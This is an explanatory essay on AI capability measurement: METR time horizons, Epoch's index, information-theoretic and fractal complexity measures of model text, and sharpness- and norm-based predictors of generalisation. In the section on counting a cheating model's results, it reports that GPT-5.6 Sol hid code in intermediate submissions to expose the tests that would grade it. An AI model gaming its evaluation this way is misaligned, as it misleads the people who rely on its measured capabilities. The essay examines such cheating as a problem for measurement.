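Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated lengths fall within a factor of 4. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are probably too long on average, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR considers its correction for this very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in the horizons from zero to 60%.

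With these changes, the result mostly stays within METR's confidence interval, but only because the interval is so wide. For Opus 4.6, it runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR thinks the interval is wide mainly because the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to estimate it, but the suite used for these estimates had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A shortage of tasks had earlier caused problems at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task from two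 to four hours. The suite then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours.

### Counting a cheating model's results

Better coverage would not have fixed METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. For example, it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR (2026) computed the horizon under each possible treatment of these attempts:

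| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several long tasks that would have shown where the curve crosses 50%. METR does not consider any of the estimates robust.

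The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which row to use, because the rows measure different things. When a model finds the hidden answer, the result doesn't show whether it can do the work.

METR has since extended the suite. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks far longer than the old ones, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is well beyond the old 16-hour limit, so the work-week figure depends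 heavily on how well METR has estimated the lengths of the new tasks.

### A straight line on one chart, an exponential on the other

On Epoch's index, the best models improve by a roughly steady number of points a year. In METR's hours, they improve by a roughly steady multiple. Ho and colleagues linked the two by fitting a line between their capability values, C, and the logarithm of METR's horizons:

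time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85. For three well-known models, it gives values close to the horizons that Lee reports:

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 40 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 h | 3 h |

Adding 0.19 to C doubles the horizon, wherever the model starts. That is about 4.5 points on the public index, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 5. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 and implies a doubling time of about four months. (Their main text says five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four.)

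The two charts look different mainly because of their units. METR's curve has the same form as Epoch's, with ln h in place of a model's capability and ln t in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch publishes the capability value itself, while METR publishes h, the exponential of its equivalent value.

Even METR's raw scores grow steadily. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of raw score on METR's suite. We would expect this if the tasks were spread evenly over the logarithm of length. The range from 1 second to 30 hours spans just under 17 doublings, so each would cover about 6% of the tasks.

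The exponential is still more than an artefact. METR timed people independently of the models, and those times could have been unrelated to which tasks models can do, but they turned out to predict success fairly well. This doesn't show that capability grows exponentially. If capability were proportional to hours, the 426-minute step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than the 293 minutes gained from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd, and it would happen again whenever the horizon more than doubled. On Epoch's index, such a step is worth about 6 points.

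METR doesn't always use hours to judge the speed of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's November report on Anthropic, which used Epoch's index. The report found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If the mapping from the index to hours still held, the doubling time would have halved.

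### Does human time grow exponentially with difficulty?

Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because of how human completion times increase with difficulty, rather than because of how AI improves. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by ten. If models improved by a steady one unit a year, their time horizon would then grow tenfold each year.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in human test-takers. Their completion times tend to be roughly lognormal (the logarithms follow a bell curve), and a more able person tends to take a constant fraction of a less able person's time. METR's data also fit multiplicative errors reasonably well. On tasks taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors it hired.

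A task's length therefore depends on who is timed. If METR had timed people who were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But if METR's contractors were especially slow on long tasks, perhaps because they didn't know the code, both the horizons and the growth rate would be wrong.

Establishing the exponential requires a measure of difficulty other than time, so multiplicative differences between people are not enough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides such a measure by estimating how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, then fitting a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. Over most of the range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, as Lewis's suggestion requires. But the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that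 range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains.

So the claim holds approximately, with a gap in the middle. However, Fithian's difficulty scale depends on a link function, as Epoch's does. The pattern also doesn't extend to all software work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and METR doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

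### Did joining two task sets produce the 2024 bend?

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Lewis suspects that newer benchmarks created the bend in Epoch's index, and suggests that the transition from SWAA to HCAST tasks may have created a similar bend in METR's data.

Long tasks should separate models more sharply than short ones, because success rates per step compound, as they did for the ten-token answers. If an HCAST task requires twenty SWAA-like steps, raising the rate per step from 95% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 36% to 82%. A steadily improving model's score could therefore rise slowly through the short tasks and faster once it reached the long ones. Lewis finds that raw scores on METR's suite start to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the SWAA tasks end. A difference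 in slope between the short and long tasks would also explain why passing more short tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon.

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that leaving out the SWAA tasks hardly matters for recent models. METR found that it changed the results in its March post, which start with GPT-4, by less than 10%. The horizons that Lee reports still speed up over that period:

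| Step | Horizon | Months between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 min | 21 | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 min to 3 h | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 h | 6 | 3.0 months |

A 10% change in any of these horizons would barely affect the doubling times. The last row is much less certain than the others. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time in that row would be about 8 months.

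If anything, Fithian's curve makes the acceleration look larger. The step from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months, even though it falls mostly in the flat region, where a tenfold gain is easy. The step from o1 to Opus 4.6 was an 18-fold gain over a harder stretch, and it took 14 months. This comparison is rough because Fithian's method also changes the horizons.

The join matters more for the earliest models, whose horizons depend almost entirely on SWAA. If GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds, then horizons doubled every 5.5 months from GPT-2 in early 2019 to GPT-4. If it was 3 seconds, they doubled every 7.8 months. Both rates are slower than the rate since o1, but how much growth sped up depends a good deal on which value is right. METR's January note nevertheless says that the choice between the two values makes little difference.

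Joining the two sets may therefore have exaggerated the bend, but it probably didn't create it. Outside the joined suite, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every 2 to 6 months. This gives some support for the recent speed but doesn't show whether progress was slower before. Looking for the bend in HCAST tasks alone would be a better test, but the early models solve too few of them to give a reliable starting rate.

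### METR's limits on interpretation

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor who is new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover what an experienced employee does in a day.

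A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. The headline figure is for self-contained, clearly specified tasks that a program can grade. Models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

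Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and growing. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of the research tasks that models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is evidence against using the chart to forecast research work, but it doesn't contradict METR's measurements, which are of different tasks.

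METR also cautions against treating the horizon as a list of jobs to delegate. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because failures on longer tasks can take more human effort to repair. Horizons of months or years are even less well defined, because most projects of that length involve other people, and METR's January note reports no tasks that require a model to go back and forth with a person.

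Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it is hard to name anything of substance we learn from the benchmark, partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. This seems too strong for the growth rate. If all of METR's task lengths were off by the same factor of two, the doubling time would be unchanged. The lengths also span a factor of about 10,000, so METR estimates that errors that grew with length would not change it much. The objection is stronger for a single model's horizon, and METR agrees that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

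## Can one number say how complex a model's behaviour is?

Capability indices and time horizons describe how well a model performs. A complexity measure is a number meant to describe how complicated a network, its learned function or its behaviour is. The standard measures for behaviour such as written text come from information theory, and random noise scores highest on them.

### Why noise comes out on top

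Entropy is the average amount of information, in bits, that it takes to specify a random outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. A language model that chose every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce 15.6 bits per token. This is the highest entropy possible with that vocabulary, but the output would be gibberish.

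The Kolmogorov complexity, or algorithmic complexity, of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It applies to a single string instead of a set of probabilities. A short program can print a million zeros, but a typical run of coin tosses needs a program about as long as the run. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

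No algorithm can compute this length for every string, and the value also depends, up to a constant, on the programming language. In practice, people compress the string with a file compressor and use the size of the result as an upper bound, which can be very loose. A short program can generate the digits of π, but an ordinary compressor shrinks them no more than it would random digits.

All three measures count the information needed to reproduce something exactly. A description of noise has to list every detail, because no detail helps to predict another. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, point out that these measures therefore rate an ideal gas, whose molecules move independently, as more complex than the systems that complexity researchers study. Some theorists respond by placing complexity midway between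 order and randomness, but intermediate entropy isn't enough to make something complex. A box that contains a crystal and a gas has intermediate entropy, and few people would call it complex.

### Measuring entropy at several resolutions

Another answer is to report complexity as a function of resolution. In 2002, Costa, Goldberger and Peng proposed multiscale entropy, which does this for series of measurements such as the intervals between heartbeats. The analyst replaces each run of τ consecutive values with its average, so that for τ = 2 the series 1, 5, 2, 4, 6, 0 becomes 3, 3, 3, and then computes the sample entropy of the shortened series. Sample entropy is high if stretches that match for a few values, within a tolerance, often stop matching at the next value. Repeating the calculation for larger τ gives a curve of entropy against τ.

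White noise, in which every value is independent of the others, has higher entropy than 1/f noise at τ = 1, according to *Nonlinear Dynamics in Complexity Quantification* (2022), but lower entropy once τ exceeds 5, according to *Review of Nonlinear Methods and Modelling*. Averaging four independent values halves their typical fluctuation, so more stretches of white noise match and its entropy falls. In 1/f noise, the slow swings are larger than the fast ones, and averaging removes less of the slow swings.

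The same review describes a similar reversal in heartbeats. At τ = 1, patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, had by far the highest entropy, while healthy people and patients with heart failure had the same lower value. Above τ = 6, healthy people had higher entropy than either patient group.

### The complexity profile

Bar-Yam's complexity profile gives a system made of many parts a separate value at each scale. Allen and colleagues use "scale" for the number of parts that share a piece of information. The profile at scale k is the amount of information that k or more parts share, so at scale 1 it is the entropy of the whole system.

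Suppose a system has twelve parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The parts might all be independent, they might form four independent blocks of three parts that always have the same value, or all twelve might always have the same value.

| | Independent | Blocks of three | All identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 12 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Scales 2 and 3 | 0 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Scales 4 to 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
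| Sum over the twelve scales | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The independent parts are the most complex at scale 1, the blocks at scales 2 and 3, and the identical parts from scale 4 upwards. With N parts in blocks of m, the profile is N/m bits at every scale up to m and zero above that. The profile summed over all scales is therefore N bits, whatever the block size.

The sum stays fixed because a bit that k parts share counts once at each scale from 1 to k, or k times in all, just as it would if we added up the information in each part separately. Allen and colleagues prove that this holds for any system, so the total depends only on the individual parts, not on how they are related. To get one number from the profile, we have to pick a scale or weight the scales unequally, much as Artificial Analysis chooses weights for its index.

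Even the full profile can be hard to interpret. Suppose three bits always contain an even number of 1s, so that any two determine the third. The profile is 2 bits at scale 1, 2 bits at scale 2 and −1 bit at scale 3. The last value is negative because the three bits are related as a group but no two are related on their own. Allen and colleagues offer a second curve, which has no negative values and shows how much each extra bit of description can convey about the parts. In this example, each of the first two bits of description conveys 1.5 bits, because it can carry information about more than one part. The area under this curve is also fixed, at 3.

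Calculating a profile exactly also takes a lot of computation. Thirty parts can form over a billion groups, and a layer of a neural network may have thousands of units. Approximations exist, but an analyst would still have to decide what counts as a part.

### Fractal exponents of text

If a property of a text changed by the same factor each time the resolution doubled, one exponent could summarise the whole curve, as it does for a coastline's measured length. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) looked for such exponents in how language models predict text.

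For each token, the researchers took the probability p that a model assigned to it and computed −log p, which is large for unexpected tokens. They rescaled these values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them up along the document. The running total rises in passages that are hard to predict and falls in easy ones. They used the first 2,048 tokens of long documents from eight parts of The Pile, a public collection of text, and fitted three power laws. The values below are for Google's PaLM 2-L.

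| Exponent | What it describes | Median value | Value if tokens were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, self-similarity | how fast the chance that the total has barely moved falls with the number of tokens | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| H, Hurst | how fast the range of the total grows, relative to the spread of the single values | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| J, Joseph | how fast the standard deviation of the total's change grows | 0.49 | 0.5 |

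H takes sensible values in extreme cases. It was highest for program code, at 0.79, and was 0.50 for mathematics documents, which consist of unrelated questions.

But the three exponents differ, although they would all be equal in fractional Brownian motion, the idealised process behind these methods. The paper also gives a formula under which the standard deviation should grow at the rate H, so J should equal H. On Wikipedia articles H was 0.74, which suggests long-range dependence, while J was 0.52, close to what independent tokens would give. The margins of error were at most 0.01. The documents may be too short, since the formula holds only in the long run, but at these lengths no single exponent describes the process.

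Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tested whether the exponents predict benchmark scores across twelve models. The usual predictor is bits per byte (BPB), the average number of bits a model needs to encode a byte of text, where lower is better. BPB alone predicted a combined score on three benchmarks with an adjusted R² of 0.717. Using the sum 1/BPB + H instead raised this to 0.891. Combining S or J with BPB did not improve the prediction.

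Most of that gain seems to come from using 1/BPB instead of BPB. Across the twelve models, 1/BPB ranges from 0.90 to 1.64 and H only from 0.64 to 0.69, so adding H raises every model's score by nearly the same amount. Refitting the paper's published, rounded figures gives an adjusted R² of about 0.69 for BPB, 0.84 for 1/BPB and 0.84 for 1/BPB + H. H alone reaches about 0.82, so it tracks benchmark scores, but adding it to 1/BPB improves the fit little.

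Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) later applied S and H to text written by models. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, they generated over 240,000 articles with three models and compared them with human articles on the same subjects. Settings that produced a higher H tended to produce worse articles, as judged by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. That makes sense, because a text that repeats itself endlessly has an H close to 1. The researchers warn that the exponents may be unreliable for single documents.

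H depended more on the prompt than on the model. Knowing how the model was prompted removed 19.7% of the uncertainty about H, and knowing which model wrote the text removed 4.8%. An H value for a model's writing therefore means little without the prompts used to produce that writing.

### The correlation dimension of model output

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, used the probabilities that a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. The logarithms of these probabilities at one position form a list of about 100,000 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. Two points are close together if the model expects similar continuations at both positions. The share of pairs of points closer than a distance ε grows as a power of ε, and the exponent of that power is the correlation dimension.

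| Text | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|
| A short pattern repeated over and over | about 1.8 |
| Program code | about 5 |
| Long articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* | about 6.5 |
| Randomly shuffled text | typically above 10 |

Noise again scores highest, but the measure has some good properties. Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits each changed the values by only 0.14 on average. Rewriting Japanese novels entirely in phonetic characters raised the average only from 6.44 to 6.57, even though the text became much more repetitive by a measure that counts repeated words.

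The dimension depends more on the text than on the model. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, it ranged from 3.28 to 8.33 across the 60 encyclopedia articles, while the averages for seven models of very different sizes ranged only from 5.88 to 6.56. The dimension also depends on how much of the preceding text the model can use. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii extended this context from one token to 32, the dimension rose from about 3 to about 8, then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts.

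In one experiment, eight models continued a list of random first names, and the dimension of their output had a rank correlation of 0.952 with their scores on a separate test of long-text writing. A high dimension was desirable here because a good continuation of a random list is itself random. However, the sample was small, and the best two models were also the largest.

The evidence on hallucination (stating invented facts) is weaker because it comes from one encyclopedia article with a long list of little-known theologians. Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked seven models to continue the list. They classed the two with dimensions above 5 as recalling names and the other five as hallucinating. In the sample outputs they print, the two classes are not far apart in accuracy. Falcon3-7B, with a dimension of 6.68, got 3 of 7 names right, and Qwen2.5-32B, with 4.42, got 2 of 9.

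A higher or lower dimension also has no fixed meaning, because incoherent text can score either way. In another test, GPT-4o wrote normal passages and deliberately incoherent ones. The dimension averaged 5.04 for the normal passages and 3.96 for the incoherent ones. Shuffling a text's words also makes it incoherent, but this raises the dimension.

### Is the range wide enough for one exponent?

An exponent summarises behaviour across resolutions only if the power law holds over a wide range of them. In *Scaling Range and Cutoffs in Empirical Fractals*, Malcai, Lidar and colleagues examined 96 plots from physics papers that reported fractals. The straight part of the plot typically covered between half a decade and two decades, where a decade is a tenfold change in resolution. *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals* notes that one decade corresponds to about two rounds of the Koch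 construction, too few to make a fractal. *Randomness and Apparent Fractality* shows that uniformly random systems, which have no fractal structure, can look fractal over a limited range.

| Study | Range of resolutions | Decades |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | at most 1 to 2,048 tokens; fitting limits not stated | at most 3.3 |
| Alabdulmohsin and Steiner | 8 to 320 tokens | 1.6 |
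| Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 20,000 tokens | about a threefold change in distance | 0.5 |

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner's range is respectable by the standards of physics, but its limits affect the result. They found an H of about 0.65 for human text, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study, and give their shorter range as one reason for the difference.

The correlation dimension is fitted over the narrowest range. For a text of 20,000 tokens, Du and Tanaka-Ishii fit the slope over a range in which the share of close pairs grows a thousandfold. With a dimension of 6.5, the share grows as the distance to the power 6.5, so the distance increases only 2.9-fold. That is about one step from one ruler to the next on the Koch curve. Any two rows of a table give an exponent, but more rows are needed to show whether it is stable.

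Du and Tanaka-Ishii acknowledge that a finite text need not follow a power law, but still treat the slope as an informative description. This is reasonable for comparing texts of the same length, with the same context length and fitting rule, but it doesn't establish that the output is self-similar. Under their fitting rule, covering even a tenfold range of distances when the dimension is 6.5 would require a single text of about 63 million tokens.

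## Can one complexity number predict how well a network generalises?

Complexity measures for networks have a more definite purpose than those for text. They are meant to show how large a network's generalisation gap is without using any new data. Learning theorists look for a guarantee of the form

test error ≤ training error + penalty

where the penalty grows with the network's complexity and shrinks with the number of training examples. Such a bound would help explain why networks work on new data. It would also let an engineer choose between two networks without setting any data aside for testing.

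The number of parameters, the most obvious measure of complexity, does not predict how well a network generalises. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that standard image networks could still learn them all. No network can predict random labels on new images better than chance, so with ten classes the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. When trained on the true labels, the same network has the same number of parameters but a far smaller gap. Some researchers have tried to repair this measure by counting effective parameters, the subject of the next section, while others have looked for a different one.

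### Norms, sharpness and geometric complexity

Norm-based measures describe the size of the weights. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The spectral norm product is the product, across all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch an input. The path norm is the square root of a sum over every route from an input to an output, where each route contributes the product of its squared weights.

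Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed. Training ends near a minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. One measure of sharpness is the curvature of the loss there, either in the steepest direction or summed over all directions (the trace). Another is how much the loss rises when the weights move a fixed distance. The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to the 1990s. Rounding the weights at a flat minimum raises the loss little, so they take fewer digits to write down.

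Geometric complexity, which Benoit Dherin and colleagues proposed in 2022, measures how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. It is the squared slope of the network's function, averaged over the training examples. A network that computes 3x has a geometric complexity of 9, whatever weights it uses to do so. But the value depends on the units of the data. If every input is doubled and the network is adjusted to give the same outputs, its geometric complexity falls to a quarter.

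Norms and sharpness appear together in PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a randomised network instead of a single one. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, set out the argument. Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. With 95% probability over the choice of training examples,

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL + ln(2√m / 0.05)) / 2m)

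Here m is the number of training examples, and KL measures how far the noisy trained network is from a distribution chosen before seeing the data. In the simplest case, KL is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². With 50,000 examples, a KL of 1,000 adds about 10 percentage points to the bound, 5,000 adds about 22, and 100,000 adds 100, so at that size the bound guarantees nothing.

More noise in the weights makes the KL divergence smaller, but at a sharp minimum it also raises the training error. The guarantee is therefore strongest for a network with small weights at a flat minimum.

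### Same function, fifty times the curvature

Suppose a network outputs w₁ × w₂ × x and should output 1 when x is 1. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. But adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.01 for (1, 1) and to 1 for (10, 0.1).

At any minimum of this loss, the second derivative is 2w₂² with respect to w₁ and 2w₁² with respect to w₂, and the mixed derivative is 2. The largest curvature is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The curvature in the other direction is zero, because the weights can move along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 without changing the loss.

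In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that this happens in any network with a layer of units that set negative numbers to zero. Unless the curvature is zero in every direction, rescaling the weights can make the largest curvature arbitrarily high without changing the function. They also considered defining flatness as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low. That volume is infinite for every minimum, so it can't distinguish between them. In the example, the low-loss region is a strip that follows the curve w₁w₂ = 1 out to infinity, and both points lie in it.

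This proves that sharp minima can generalise, but not that training produces such unbalanced weights in practice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights, keeps the layers balanced. In the example, it would favour (1, 1), whose squares sum to 2, over (10, 0.1), whose squares sum to 100.01. Raw sharpness could therefore still correlate with the generalisation gap among similarly trained networks.

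### Which rescalings do the repairs remove?

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. At both points in the example, raising w₂ by 10% increases the loss to 0.01, and the largest adaptive curvature is 4.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that multiplying individual weights by constants does not change adaptive sharpness, provided the network's function stays the same. This invariance covers rescaling a whole layer or a single unit, but not rotations that mix weights, even when they preserve the function.

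Adaptive sharpness also depends on the size of the network's outputs. Doubling all of a classifier's outputs doesn't change which class it picks, but once the training error is zero, larger outputs push both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. Dividing each input's outputs by their standard deviation removes this effect.

Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, instead search all the ways of rescaling whole layers and take the smallest trace of the curvature. For a network with D layers and no bias terms (constants added to a layer's sums), the answer has a simple formula:

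minimum sharpness = D × (T₁ × T₂ × … × T_D)^(1/D)

T₁ is the first layer's part of the trace, and so on. In the example, the two parts are 2w₂² and 2w₁², so the minimum sharpness is 2 × √(4w₁²w₂²), which is 4 at both points.

But minimum sharpness corrects only for the rescaling of whole layers. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and again should output 1 when x is 1. Its minimum sharpness is 4. Changing the first unit's weights to 10 and 0.05 leaves the function unchanged but raises the minimum sharpness to 20.2. The largest adaptive curvature is 2 in both cases. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) also warns that rescaling single units can still change flatness measures that researchers had corrected.

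Ibayashi and colleagues found that minimum sharpness rose with the generalisation gap when they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits. This is a fairly easy test, because a measure can pass it by detecting random labels, even if it can't distinguish between networks trained on the same correct labels.

### The first large tests

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures. They varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They stopped training each network at about the same loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy. Including repeats and a second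 data set, they trained over 10,000 networks.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the one with the higher measure has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and the score is the average over all pairs. This score can mislead, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowers the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

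| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm measure | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness, combined with a norm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Networks with more parameters tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what the classical argument predicts. The spectral norm measure comes from a proven bound, yet it ranked the networks worse than guessing would. The best measure in the table, an early relative of adaptive sharpness, put about 74% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. When only one setting changed, it did slightly better than the true gap with noise added. But its score was 0.82 for changes in depth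 and 0.15 for changes in dropout, the share of units switched off at random during training.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. If low sharpness explains good generalisation, it should do so under all training conditions, but a good average can hide conditions where it fails. They re-examined 24 of the measures, looking at the worst case as well as the average. For every measure, they found at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

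This standard is very strict, since one bad case is enough for a measure to fail. Some measures held up in 90% of the conditions on a data set of house numbers, but none was robust on both that set and CIFAR-10. A measure that works in 90% of conditions can't fully explain generalisation, though it could still be useful to an engineer who knew which conditions to avoid.

### Sharpness as a stand-in for the learning rate

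These tests used small images and older network designs. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness on larger data sets and on transformers, the design behind current language models, and compared it mainly with test error. The correlations below are rank correlations, and a positive value means that flatter models did better.

| Models | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection | weight decay, dropout, image alterations and others | near zero or negative |
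| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, most of them trained further on ImageNet | learning rate, length of training and others | no useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on drawings and other unusual images |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
| ResNets (an older image design) on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, image alterations and others | 0.30 for one version of the measure, −0.36 for another |

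The BERT models had nearly the same test error on ordinary sentences, so there was little variation to predict. But the accuracy of such models ranged from 5% to 55% on one set of unusual sentences, and sharpness did not predict that variation either.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, explains much of the pattern. Higher rates tend to lead to flatter minima, and they often help a ResNet trained from scratch. But CLIP has already been trained on a much larger data set, and a high rate during further training overwrites more of what it learned, so its flattest versions did worse on unusual images. The learning rate therefore confounds the relationship between sharpness and generalisation, much as release date confounds correlations between benchmarks.

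This also helps explain the earlier successes. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size (the number of examples per training step), momentum and weight decay affect the noise in training much as the learning rate does. A study that mostly varies these settings may keep finding the same trend. Among their own ResNets, sharpness tracked test error well within each group that used the same image alterations, but not across groups.

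They also used a simple linear model to show why no definition of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. A suitably scaled adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values if we average over perturbations, and the largest absolute value if we take the worst perturbation. Suppose the coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) fit the training data equally well. The first solution has lower average-case sharpness (3 against 4) but higher worst-case sharpness (3 against 1), so the two versions disagree about which solution should generalise better. The correct choice depends on whether the true relationship involves a few inputs or many, which neither version measures.

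### Is a universal bound possible?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved a more general limit. If a network has enough parameters to fit almost any labels, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every source of data.

Suppose a network perfectly fits 1,000 training examples with two classes. If its function is also right for all other inputs, its test error is close to zero. If the labels are random outside the training set, its test error is close to 50%. The network and training set are the same in both cases, so any prediction of test error computed from them alone is also the same, and it must be wrong by about 25 percentage points or more in at least one case.

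A bound may also use knowledge of the learning algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues showed that if the algorithm learns some kinds of data well, no bound can be tight for it on all kinds of data.

If a formula predicts generalisation well, these results mean that it must do so partly because of the kind of data or the way of training, so researchers should say which conditions it assumes. They could still find a bound that assumes something about the data, for example that the labels of photographs aren't random. They could also find a measure that ranks networks well in practice, which is all that Jiang and colleagues asked for.

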